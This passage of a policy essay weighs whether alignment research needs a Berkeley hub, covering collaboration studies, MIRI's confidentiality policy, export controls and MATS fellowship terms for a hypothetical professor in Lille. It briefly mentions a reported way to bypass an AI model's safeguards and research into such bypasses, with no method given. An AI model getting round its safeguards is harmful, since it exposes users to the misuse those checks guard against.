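The cancellation did the most harm to collaboration between academics who worked far apart on closely related subjects. Established alignment academics outside the Bay Area are in much the same position, because they have colleagues in Berkeley with similar interests whom they would never meet by chance. LessWrong's revival, which grew partly out of short visits, is a similar case.

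Catalini cautions that a short stay may have less effect than years in the same building, and researchers who became neighbours in Paris took at least two years to start publishing together. A conference introduces people, but they need a way to keep talking afterwards, and anyone refused a visa misses the introduction as well.

### Who moves and who gains

Researchers choose whether to move, and those who do may differ from those who stay in ways that no data set records. Even a perfect estimate of how much movers gain would be little help in predicting the effect on a professor who had to give up a laboratory, doctoral students and a spouse's job. The studies count patents and papers, but not the research that someone fails to do during a difficult year of settling in.

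Gains in a hub can come with losses elsewhere. When a top inventor leaves New Jersey for California, the 6% rise in local patenting does not include any fall in New Jersey. Murata and Nakajima simulated the effects of state tax differences, which change patenting mostly by drawing inventors from one place to another. The differences lowered patenting by as much as 65% in some places and raised it by as much as 72% in others. Waldinger's evidence suggests that colleagues left behind may lose little, in which case concentrating people could raise total output, but working out that total also requires measuring changes outside the hub.

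Moving can help a researcher's career without increasing the amount of research done. In alignment, people who live in Berkeley can more easily find a colleague to vouch for them when they apply for a job. If that helps one of them get a post that would otherwise have gone to an equally good researcher in Ohio, the move has benefited that person but not the field.

### From patents to alignment

Alignment differs from most of the research in these studies in ways that could make distance matter more or less. The field is young, its researchers disagree about which problems to work on, and many of their ideas are still unwritten. Remote teams seem to have the most trouble with work at this early stage, so alignment researchers may gain more from being together than the average scientist does. But experiments on a trained model are easier to share, because two people on different continents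 can run the same code and look at the same results.

In the Paris study, the laboratories that gained most from new neighbours were those that had little in common with them beforehand. Many people in Berkeley already read the same forums and go to the same events, which is a reason to doubt that adding more people like them would help much. By that reasoning, the hub would benefit more from contact with a mathematician or an economist who has never been part of the community, and such people often have permanent university posts elsewhere.

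Working near each other for a long time can also make researchers more alike. Catalini found that after five or more years in the same building, laboratories became about 20% more similar in the papers they cited, even excluding their joint work. After they separated, their citations became less similar again. This supports the worry in *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* that too much concentration leads to groupthink, although citing similar papers may also mean that researchers have learned useful things from each other.

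The data on papers end in 2020, before researchers had AI systems that could write much of their code and run experiments. Remote team members have tended to do this kind of technical work. If AI systems take over more of it, remote colleagues may have to contribute mainly ideas, which people seem to find harder to develop together remotely.

### An illustrative trade-off

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 alignment researchers live in a hub and each gets 15% more done there than elsewhere. Together they gain the equivalent of 75 full-time researchers. Suppose also that 200 academics elsewhere would work on alignment half time if they could read the hub's drafts, join its discussions and find collaborators there. They would add the equivalent of 100 full-time researchers. If the field could have only one of these gains, it should choose the academics.

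The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Residents would have to gain 20% each to match the academics' contribution. Other changes can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Gain from the hub | Added by the academics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 100 |
| Each resident gains 5% | 25 | 100 |
| Each resident gains 30% | 150 | 100 |
| Academics get half as much done per hour | 75 | 50 |
| Half the academics would have done the same work anyway | 75 | 50 |
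| Only 60 academics take part | 75 | 30 |

None of the studies gives the right figure for the residents' gain. An inventor might gain 15% in a cluster eight times as large, according to the original estimate, but that estimate may not reflect cause and effect. The number of academics who would take part is even less certain, because many may prefer other research, and access to a shared document won't change that preference.

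An academic who can move without great sacrifice may still do more for the field by moving. That person would produce 1.15 researchers' worth of output working full time in the hub, compared with 0.5 working half time at home. But 0.5 of the 0.65 gain would come from the extra hours, which a funder could also get by paying the academic to work full time at home. The move itself would add only 0.15.

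The field can also usually keep the hub and include the academics. If the 500 residents stay where they are and the 200 academics join from home, together they do the work of 675 researchers, compared with 575 from the hub alone. The residents would have to spend some time answering questions, reviewing drafts and hosting visitors, but this would cancel out the academics' contribution only if it took 17% of the residents' working time, or about seven hours of a 40-hour week.

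Under more pessimistic assumptions, the academics get half as much done per hour and half of them would have done the same work anyway, so they add only 25. Residents could then spend only about an hour and three-quarters a week on them before the field lost more than it gained. That would be enough to share notes and comment on a few drafts, but probably not to supervise a newcomer's whole project.

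Openness could also make residents less willing to speak freely. If it reduced each resident's gain from 15% to 10%, the hub would lose the equivalent of 25 researchers, but in the original example the field would still be ahead by the equivalent of 75.

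## Whether confidential research needs everyone in one place

The other main argument for the hub is the need for secrecy. Some alignment findings could speed up dangerous AI or help attackers, and once a researcher writes one down or sends it to someone, others can copy it and nobody can take it back. Defenders of the hub conclude that sensitive work should stay among people who have learned to trust one another by meeting regularly, which in alignment mostly means people in the Bay Area.

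Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because a small, carefully chosen group can have members in different countries. The defenders also have to show that living near each other protects a secret better than contracts and secure computers do.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

MIRI made the best-known attempt to do alignment research in private. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

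The policy covered a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for a different basis for optimisation (the process by which a machine learning system gets better at its task) that people could understand from the start. They wrote software to test their ideas. Soares said MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon, but MIRI continued to publish some of its more theoretical work.

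Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and alignment results like it would be safe to publish. An engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. An alignment result like this might lead to more powerful AI years later. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a new idea was, so he favoured long delays before release.

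He accepted that the danger was smaller if very capable AI was close, because new theory would have little time to affect how people built it. Anyone who now thinks such AI is close therefore has less reason than MIRI had in 2018 to keep basic theory secret.

Secrecy was also meant to help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats and in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious approval process. These are the researchers' own impressions, and some of them come from retreats, which people can attend without moving.

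The remaining reasons were about time and attention. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders is slow, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from them. He added that early scientific work had often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated, perhaps because they didn't have to keep putting their ideas in other people's terms. That supports working without interruption, and if anything it counts against living in a busy hub.

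None of these reasons depends on Berkeley. But Soares told applicants that they had to be there in person to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. He offered help with relocating but did not explain the requirement.

### What the policy cost, and what came of the research

MIRI expected confidentiality to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere, and would do less to speed up their work. Recruiting would be harder because MIRI would have fewer chances to work with people before hiring them. Donors would have less to judge it by. If MIRI released a result late, somebody else might already have spent months finding it independently.

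Soares called the loss of collaboration with outside researchers working on the same problems "a real cost and not worth dismissing". He invited them to get in touch and perhaps join the team. Joining would not have given an academic who could not move to Berkeley access to the projects MIRI cared about most.

He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall, but slow progress was one of his reasons for giving up on the programme two years later. According to MIRI's 2020 update, he did not know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said that what seems to be the same programme, though with later dates, was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. MIRI had published much of its agent foundations team's work,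 and the same employee praised that team for ideas that are now basic to discussions of agency in AI.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails in public too. But outside experts might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, and they can't easily help work out what went wrong while the details remain private. The academics the policy excluded missed less than they might have feared, because the work achieved little.

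During the pandemic, MIRI's staff were spread over several rural groups, but most of its research was still nondisclosed by default. MIRI evidently thought it could keep secrets without having everyone in one place.

### Publication review at AI companies

AI companies also hold research back, with more mixed motives. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound.

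The employee said the review also influenced which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may block. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

This is anonymous testimony about one company, and reviewers may have had safety reasons they didn't share with authors. Still, it shows that withholding a paper is weak evidence that the paper was dangerous. An outsider can't tell whether the company was worried about attackers, competitors or bad publicity.

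An academic who lives near OpenAI has no more right to read its unpublished papers than one in Nairobi. The one nearby may be more likely to hear about them from a friend, but that is a leak, and a company that takes confidentiality seriously would want to prevent it.

### Rules and neighbours

A group can keep a finding confidential in two ways. It can control access formally, with a list of approved people, contracts, secure computers and a record of who looked at what. Or it can rely on members living and working near each other, so that they tell people they know and trust them to be discreet.

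Industries with sensitive technology have used rules to protect it for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI companies adopt the technology control plans common among defence contractors and chipmakers. These plans cover physical and computer security, training, checks on staff and regular self-assessment. An AI company would also need to log what people type into its internal models and the models' responses, because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in any file.

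This proposal would make checks stricter for people who could do more damage. Most employees would need only basic screening. People who query unreleased models or test whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks would be asked about their foreign contacts and financial ties. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would face the most rigorous checks, though even they would not be screened on whether they live near their colleagues.

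Having everyone in one place has some advantages for confidentiality. Researchers can discuss sensitive work in person, which leaves no file to steal. Someone in the local community who is known for sharing secrets may lose friends and the endorsements that employers rely on, whereas a company may find it hard to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a person abroad.

But a close community also gives people many opportunities to talk. Transformer suggests that almost every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at one of the leading AI companies. Information spreads quickly through these relationships, even when it is confidential, and an indiscreet conversation at a party leaves no record that a security team could find.

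Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher has a 1% chance each year of letting a secret slip to any one friend elsewhere in the field. A Berkeley resident with 15 such friends has about a 14% chance of telling at least one of them. A colleague in Edinburgh with two such friends has about a 2% chance. If there is also a 5% chance that somebody steals the secret from the Edinburgh colleague's computer, the total risk in Edinburgh is about 7%. Even if nobody could hack the computer in Berkeley, the Edinburgh colleague would be the greater risk only if the chance of theft were above about 12%.

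Letting a secret slip to a friend who is a careful researcher at another nonprofit does less harm than letting it slip to a competitor. No published figures seem to settle whether secrets leak more when researchers work in one place or when they are spread out, so defenders of the hub can't assume that distance makes a secret less safe.

Organisations with a great deal to lose already work across long distances. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and staff in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in both places. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of the company's model Fable 5 before its release in June 2026.

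A professor working alone lacks the security staff of a government institute, and the professor's university may have poor computer security and no way of vetting people. A company could still lend the professor a secure laptop, keep the model on its own servers and log every query. For more sensitive work, it could invite the professor to its offices for a few weeks.

### Where nationality is the bar

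For some sensitive work, moving to Berkeley would not help, because the obstacle is citizenship or immigration status. Under American export rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California has, in law, exported it to the employee's home country. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the rule doesn't apply to citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees. A Canadian engineer who has spent ten years in Berkeley on work visas, without getting a green card, still counts as a foreign person.

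The rule also applies to face-to-face conversations. Berkeley Lab's guidance, *Above EAR99*, lists taking part in meetings about controlled technology and sharing unpublished know-how as examples of deemed exports.

An employer can apply for a licence, but each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Just Security notes that there are some exceptions for citizens of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese citizens. Separate rules on weapons technology are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Companies may have to keep Chinese staff out of some tests of a model for weapons-related knowledge altogether, even if those staff can use the model for other work.

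On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. It had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and feared this would help cyberattackers. Anthropic understood the order to bar every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

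The order therefore affected foreign staff, including people who had already moved to San Francisco to work there. As worded, it also covered the British employees of the AI Security Institute, whose colleagues had helped test Fable.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff. His letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, applied only to Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter made no exemption for Fable 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

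Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do all this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to say the company has released its technology to someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer, because that person never sees the model's weights or source code. The case for calling it a release is stronger for employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that had alarmed the government.

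The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but the government could impose similar ones on another model. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. If officials revived it, a foreign researcher who had given up a permanent post to move to California could suddenly lose access to those models.

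### Which alignment work is sensitive

Most alignment research needs none of these precautions. Just Security expects that most employees, even at the leading companies, will never need to see controlled information. The table gives a rough division, and its last column describes what would be reasonable rather than what any law requires.

| Kind of work | Main danger | Reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|
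| Handling the weights or source code of an unreleased model | Theft of the whole model | Secure systems and the strictest vetting |
| Testing an unreleased model for help with weapons or cyberattacks | The answers may be dangerous in themselves | Vetting, logs and sometimes limits by nationality |
| Finding ways round a released model's safeguards | Attackers could use them before a repair | Tell the developer first and publish later |
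| Developing new theories of learning or optimisation | They might lead to more powerful AI | Ask a few trusted readers before publishing |
| Studying small models that anyone can download | Usually little | None beyond ordinary care |
| Proving theorems about agents, or criticising published work | Usually little | None |

The fourth row, where MIRI placed its own research, is the hardest to judge. MIRI was cautious even about theory with no practical engineering use. Anna Salamon, one of its board members, recalled that MIRI had worried about whether logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was dangerous before releasing it. If the whole field applied this standard, researchers would share very little.

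For the last two rows, confidentiality is no reason to withhold a draft from a distant professor, even if the author feels more comfortable with familiar readers.

Professors also have a legal reason to prefer open work. The export rules exempt fundamental research, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines as research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A professor who agrees to keep a company's results secret may lose that exemption. If the work involves controlled technology, the professor might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory.

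## What the MATS fellowship asks of a professor with a family

Most alignment research is not secret, so a professor who wants to take it up mainly needs to learn the field and meet the people in it. The best-known way to do both is the fellowship run by MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS counts 631 alumni, and 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

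The fellowship's written terms are quite flexible and mention family obligations as a reason for working remotely. But MATS or a mentor decides whether to grant most exceptions, and some can't be combined.

### The terms for January to April 2027

The next fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027 in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all. MATS also pays for their travel and housing and provides an office and weekday lunch and dinner. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and has a research manager who helps the project progress.

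The same page sets out several exceptions:

- Remote work: MATS decides case by case, depending mainly on what the mentor prefers. Many mentors are open to it, especially when family or other obligations make attendance difficult.
- Half time: MATS may reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities". The stipend falls in proportion, and these fellows should still attend most events.
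- Dates: a fellow with urgent prior commitments may be able to arrive late or leave early.
- Visas: MATS supports J-1 visas for Berkeley, but anyone who needs one cannot take part half time in the United States. They can do so only remotely or from Britain.
- London: people who cannot get a US visa can probably go to London instead, but MATS offers no visa support there.
- Extension: fellows can apply to continue for 6 or 12 months in Berkeley, in London or, if their mentor agrees, remotely. About 80% of recent applicants got in.

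In its LessWrong announcement, MATS describes the remote option more strictly, as something for "exceptional candidates". It doesn't seem to publish how many people ask to work remotely or half time, or how many get permission.

### One professor, eight options

Suppose a tenured mathematics professor in Lille, France, wants to try alignment research. She teaches in the spring and has two children, aged 10 and 15, and a husband who works in the city. She is a French citizen with no right to work in the United States or Britain.

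French professors must teach 192 hours of tutorials or 128 hours of lectures a year. A professor who teaches half of her tutorial hours in a 12-week spring term spends eight hours a week in class, and preparation and marking might take another eight. A full-time fellowship would bring her to 56 hours a week, not counting doctoral supervision and email. A half-time fellowship would bring her to 36, which is hard but possible.

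Her department might let her do all her teaching in the autumn, but she would have to arrange that before she knew whether she had a place. MATS closed applications on 6 September and makes offers in early to mid-November, well into the autumn term and only nine to eleven weeks before the fellowship starts. She would be rearranging her year for a small chance of getting in. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes in the field accept 3% to 10% of applicants.

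The table assumes that MATS has offered her a place.

| Option | Where it fails | What would make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Full time in Berkeley | Spring teaching | Leave from her university, and 12 weeks apart from her family or a temporary move for all four |
| Half time in Berkeley | The J-1 rule | Nothing that she or her university can do |
| Full time in London | Spring teaching | Leave, and permission to be in Britain that she arranges herself |
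| Half time in London | Possibly at the British border | MATS's consent to half time, and British rules that allow the work |
| Full time from Lille | Spring teaching | Leave, and a willing mentor |
| Half time from Lille | Nowhere, if others agree | MATS's consent to half time, and a willing mentor |
| Extension from Lille | She must complete the fellowship first | One of the other options |
| A summer fellowship | Exams and school in June | A late start, and a new application |

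Half time in London works better for her than for most French academics. The train from Lille takes about an hour and a half, so she could spend two or three days a week in the office and the rest at home. A colleague in Toulouse would have to fly. French citizens can visit Britain without a visa, but visitors face restrictions on paid work. She would have to find out whether these apply to a research stipend. MATS promises to cover travel to and from London, but this may not include a ticket every week.

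Working half time from Lille is the only option for January that requires no leave, no visa and no nights away. She would receive $9,600, a mentor and a computing budget. But MATS would have to let her work half time, and a mentor would have to accept her as a remote fellow. If MATS allowed half-time work for half of the admitted applicants in her position, and half of the mentors accepted remote fellows, only about a quarter of such applicants would get both. These fractions are invented, but depending on two discretionary decisions is riskier than depending on one. As a civil servant, she would generally also need her university's permission for paid outside work.

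Lille is nine hours ahead of Berkeley for most of the programme. A talk at 5 p.m. in California starts at 2 a.m. in France, so she would miss many of the events that MATS expects half-time fellows to attend. A mentor in London would be only an hour behind her.

The extension would suit her well because it pays $7,680 a month, according to MATS, and doesn't require her to leave home. But she can't apply for it directly. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, both of which they get during the first 12 weeks.

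Her best choice may be to wait for the summer. The 2026 summer programme ran from June to August, according to MATS, which has run three fellowships a year since that autumn. By June she has exams to mark but few classes. Her children's holidays begin in early July, and her husband, like any full-year employee in France, has at least five weeks of paid leave. She could start late and take the family to Berkeley for part of the summer, or work full time from home. The clash with teaching therefore comes partly from the January dates, although a summer in Berkeley still depends on a visa and on the family wanting to go.

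### Leave, tenure and money

With a year's notice, she could apply for research leave. Professors at French universities can compete for six or twelve months of paid leave. As civil servants, they can also ask for unpaid leave or a secondment to another employer, and they keep the right to return to public service, so a 12-week fellowship need not put her tenure at risk.

If the fellowship goes well, the professor later risks having to give up her chair. MATS tries to move people into full-time safety work, and many of those jobs are in the Bay Area. A secondment can postpone the choice between her chair and the new job for some years, but eventually she would have to make it. A younger fellow who takes the same job after finishing a doctorate gives up much less.

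She also has doctoral students, who chose her as their supervisor and may have three years of funding. She can supervise a mathematics student by video for 12 weeks without much harm. The same absence is more serious for a colleague who runs a laboratory, because somebody has to train the students on the equipment and be responsible for it.

If the professor goes to Berkeley alone, MATS pays for her housing, so California prices hardly affect her. But her husband has to look after two children while keeping his job. If she were divorced and had the children every other week, she would need her former husband to take them for all 12 weeks or agree to let her take them abroad. She would face a similar problem if one of her parents needed daily care, and a travel grant would not solve it.

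Taking the family is expensive. MATS covers the fellow's own travel and housing, and says fellows share housing with one another. Suppose a furnished flat for four costs $5,000 a month, flights for the other three cost $1,000 each, and health insurance and after-school care together cost $1,000 a month. Over three months the family would spend $21,000, more than her whole stipend before tax. These prices are assumptions, but even if the flat cost $1,000 a month less, she would have only $1,200 left.

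Her husband would probably lose three months' pay as well. The spouse of a J-1 visitor has to apply for permission to work, and the permission could easily arrive after the fellowship ended. The children would miss more than a quarter of the French school year.

If the family moved permanently, they would have to keep paying these expenses. A salary from a Bay Area AI company could cover them, but one from a small nonprofit might not, particularly if her husband could not find work.

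### How common her situation is

The largest survey of academic couples suggests that most professors at leading American universities have a partner's job to consider. *Dual-Career Academic Couples* (Schiebinger, Henderson and Gilmartin, 2008) reports a survey of 9,043 full-time academics at 13 research universities, done for Stanford's Clayman Institute. Of these, 36% had an academic partner and another 36% had a partner with a different kind of job. The remaining 28% or so were single or had a partner who stayed at home.

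The Society Pages (2012) puts the number of academics surveyed at 30,000, which implies that about 30% replied. People who had struggled to find two jobs may have been more likely to answer, so the survey could overstate the problem.

Among those with academic partners, 47% reported that the relationship had reduced their professional mobility, compared with 39% of those whose partners worked outside academia, as the Lille professor's does, and 29% of those whose partners stayed at home. A partner's job does seem to make moving harder, but 61% of the people in her position did not report reduced mobility. Women with academic partners reported it more often than men did, by 54% to 41%.

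In the previous five years, 42% of academics with academic partners had applied for another post, compared with 37% of all the academics surveyed. They found it hard to accept an offer made to only one of them. When a university had recruited one partner and then found a post for the other, 88% of those involved said the first would have refused without the second post. Among women who had turned down an outside offer, the most common reason was that their partner had no satisfactory job to go to. Among men, it was a good counteroffer from their own university, followed closely by a partner or children who did not want to move.

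Schiebinger and colleagues asked about permanent jobs, whereas a 12-week fellowship doesn't require anyone's partner to find new work. Their survey is therefore better evidence about whether a professor would take a job in Berkeley afterwards than about whether she would go for the winter. It also covers only people employed at leading universities, so it misses academics who gave up their careers to follow a partner.

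### Children and moves

Elite life scientists in the United States appeared unwilling to move while they had children aged 14 to 17, according to Azoulay (2017) and two co-authors, who followed the careers of 10,051 of them. The effect seemed stronger for mothers than for fathers. The researchers attribute the unwillingness to the difficulty of taking teenagers away from their friends. They also found that the most productive scientists were more likely to move, while those with recent federal grants were less likely to.

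Many universities would have been glad to hire these people, so a shortage of offers is unlikely to be the main explanation. By this evidence, the 15-year-old in Lille is a greater obstacle to a permanent move than the 10-year-old. The family might find moving much easier in three years, when the elder child has left school, though the younger one will then be approaching 15.

FREE Policy Briefs' *Why Scientists Move (and Why Should We Care)?* (2016) describes an earlier study in which Shauman and Xie used US census data and found that children of any age limited women's moves, while only children of high-school age limited men's. The census has little information about scientists' productivity, so they could not compare mothers and fathers who were similarly productive.

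Worldwide, women in research move between countries less than men do, but the gap is narrowing. *A gender perspective on the global migration of scholars* (Zhao, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2023) traced moves through the addresses researchers gave on more than 33 million publications. Between 1998 and 2002, 4.3% of women who published moved to another country, compared with 6% of men. Between 2013 and 2017, the figures were 4.6% and 5.6%. Women who moved also went shorter distances on average, which would favour London over Berkeley for a French researcher.

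Germany is an exception that may matter for alignment, which recruits heavily from mathematics and computer science. *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021) found that in the fields with the most unequal numbers of men and women, women made up a larger share of the researchers who moved to or from Germany than of those who stayed. Women who could not move may have already left those fields, or women in them may have looked abroad for better conditions. Either way, the worldwide average may not describe the women MATS is most likely to recruit.

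Publication records pick up a move only when an author's address changes, so they would miss most 12-week stays. Interviews with researchers in sub-Saharan Africa are closer to the MATS case. DELTAS Africa, a research training initiative, offered its members grants to visit collaborators in richer countries, usually for three to six months. *An intersectional gender analysis of familial and socio-cultural drivers* reports that women and men had the same offers, but that some women with young children turned down the longer trips because they were expected to look after the children. Some men also had family reasons for not going. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they do show that family duties can keep some people from accepting a paid place, even when it is open to everybody on the same terms.

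In *Nomad scientists and the ones left behind*, Bar, Rotblat and Rechavi (2017) object that science makes people uproot their lives at the age when most of them are starting families, and then favours those who moved. They want universities to stop penalising researchers who cannot go abroad for long periods. They are concerned with young scientists seeking a first permanent post, but a professor who changes field in mid-career may face the same demand again, when she has more to leave behind.

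### Why MATS wants people to attend

MATS prefers fellows to attend in person because it regards daily contact with the cohort, and with other people in the field, as a core part of the programme. Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and have weekly short talks, parties and hikes. MATS says this gives them easy access to future collaborators and a better understanding of other people's research.

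Studies of distance support some of this, finding that researchers who work near each other form more new partnerships. The professor in Lille would arrive knowing hardly anyone. She could meet her mentor for an hour each week from anywhere, but she would have to be there in person to join the conversations over lunch.

One could reply that MATS designed the fellowship for people at the start of their careers. It welcomes applicants with any level of experience, but its job advertisement *Office Manager (London)* describes the fellows as "early-career AI Safety researchers". Shared housing and game nights can help a 25-year-old make friends in a new city and meet someone who might recommend them for a job. A professor already has a job and knows how to choose a research problem and supervise others.

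The reply is only partly right, because experience in mathematics won't teach her which alignment problems are worth working on or whom to ask. She needs contact with the field as much as the 25-year-old does, but she may not need 12 unbroken weeks of it. Two weeks in Berkeley during a school holiday, followed by regular calls, might give her most of the introductions she wants. MATS does not list this option but might allow it under its rules on remote work.

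MATS's practice also suggests that attendance matters most at the beginning. MATS estimates that about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme comes during the extension, when they can work remotely. *Program Manager*, another MATS job advertisement, mentions recent extension groups of 70 to 80 fellows, some of them working from other cities. Most of these fellows had presumably spent 12 weeks with their cohort first, so their experience fits the view that people can work apart once they know each other, but doesn't show that they could do so without first meeting in person.

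Admitting a few more remote professors would cost little. A remote fellow needs as much of a mentor's time as any other, but no flight, housing or meals. The other fellows would miss the chance to learn from her over lunch. If half the fellows stayed at home, those who came would have a much poorer experience, but a handful would make little difference. MATS could reasonably keep in-person attendance as the norm and still publish a definite half-time remote option for people with permanent posts, so that they could plan their teaching before applying.

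### Residencies for senior researchers

In 2026, MATS and Anthropic both opened programmes that suit established academics better. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a residency for up to 30 researchers a year, and Anthropic took applications for its own residency until 22 November.

| | MATS fellowship | MATS Residency | Anthropic Residency |
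|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 6 to 24 months | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months |
| Attendance | Expected, with exceptions | At least a third of the time, in London, Berkeley or Washington | San Francisco preferred, remote possible |
| Pay | $19,200 in total | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | $350,000 to $500,000 a year |
| Help with moving a family | None listed | Up to $25,000 for relocation, including a partner and children | None listed |

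The MATS Residency offers relocation money worth more than a fellow's entire stipend. Bridge, one of its three tracks, is for experienced people who are new to AI safety, and MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* recommends it to anyone who thinks "I have hard-won expertise but can't uproot my life for a fellowship". Professors can use a sabbatical of up to two years to redirect their research. MATS normally expects full-time leave but will consider part-time arrangements case by case.

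With six months of research leave, the professor in Lille could do this without moving. Six months has about 130 working days, and a third of that is about 43. If MATS counts attendance in days, she could spend two days a week in London for 22 weeks and be at home the rest of the time. MATS says the Residency, unlike the fellowship, comes with visa support for people relocating from abroad, but she would need to check that it covers someone who commutes. Her university would also have to agree to the outside salary. The next applications open in March 2027.

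Anthropic wants professors in quantitative subjects, among others, and does not require a background in machine learning. Residents work with an Anthropic mentor on a problem that the company's researchers have outlined. Start dates are flexible and remote work is more likely for short placements, so the Lille professor could ask to do a six-week residency from home in the summer. She would earn roughly $40,000 to $58,000, at least twice the stipend for a full 12-week MATS fellowship. *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a copy of the British listing on the job board Jobmeerkat, gives the location as London or remote and the pay as £265,000 to £375,000 a year.

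The difficulty comes after the residency. Anthropic is looking for people who want to move into full-time AI work, and it warns that most of its full-time research posts require relocation to San Francisco. A successful resident could go elsewhere, but an applicant who says she intends to return to her professorship may be less attractive to the company.

Seniority does not remove the visa problem either. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes another four-month programme, which pays philosophers, economists, lawyers and other scholars $100,000 to $167,000 to work on how well the company's models reason about their subjects. Fellows can work remotely within the United States, but applicants must already have the right to work there. A philosopher in Lille without that right would be ineligible, even if she was exceptional and her family was willing to move.

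All of these programmes ask for a continuous period of weeks or months, nearly always full time. That suits a professor who wants to change fields, but it is much less useful to one who wants to keep her present research and spend a day a week on alignment for the next ten years.

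## US visa rules in 2025 and 2026, and a conference held in three countries

A foreign researcher who wins a fellowship in Berkeley and arranges leave from their home institution still needs the government's permission to work in the US. The rules have become hard to plan around. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, lost a court challenge to it, and proposed two more charges of similar size.

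### Routes to a job in California

American scientists can usually move from a doctorate to a job as soon as an employer wants them. But foreign scientists need the government's approval at every step, as O'Brien (2026) points out in *Closing America's Front Door*.

| Route | Who sponsors or applies | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-1 exchange visa | A host programme that the State Department has approved | Up to six months for short-term scholars, five years for research scholars | Some visitors must then spend two years at home before they can get an H-1B or a green card |
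| H-1B work visa | An employer | Three years, usually renewable to six | A yearly quota and a lottery for most employers |
| O-1 visa | A US employer or agent | Up to three years at first | The applicant must show extraordinary ability |
| Green card (permanent residence) | Usually an employer, though some people can apply for themselves | Permanent | Long queues for people born in some countries |
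| Optional Practical Training (OPT), for work after a US degree | The university, which recommends the student | One year, or three in scientific and technical subjects | Open only to people on student visas |

Most foreign scientists in the United States arrived as students. They stay on through Optional Practical Training (OPT) and then look for an employer to sponsor them for a longer stay. According to O'Brien, three-quarters of the foreign students who earned a US science or engineering doctorate between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. The mathematics professor in Lille took her doctorate in France, so she missed this route. She could visit on a J-1, but a permanent job in Berkeley would require an H-1B, an O-1 or a green card.

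Her seniority would help, because O-1 applicants rely on evidence such as prizes, influential publications and refereeing, which professors normally accumulate over a career. People with similar records can sometimes apply for a green card without an employer. An independent researcher living on a grant might also apply for a green card this way, or find an agent to file for an O-1, but someone with two published papers would probably struggle to qualify.

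### Why universities have it easier

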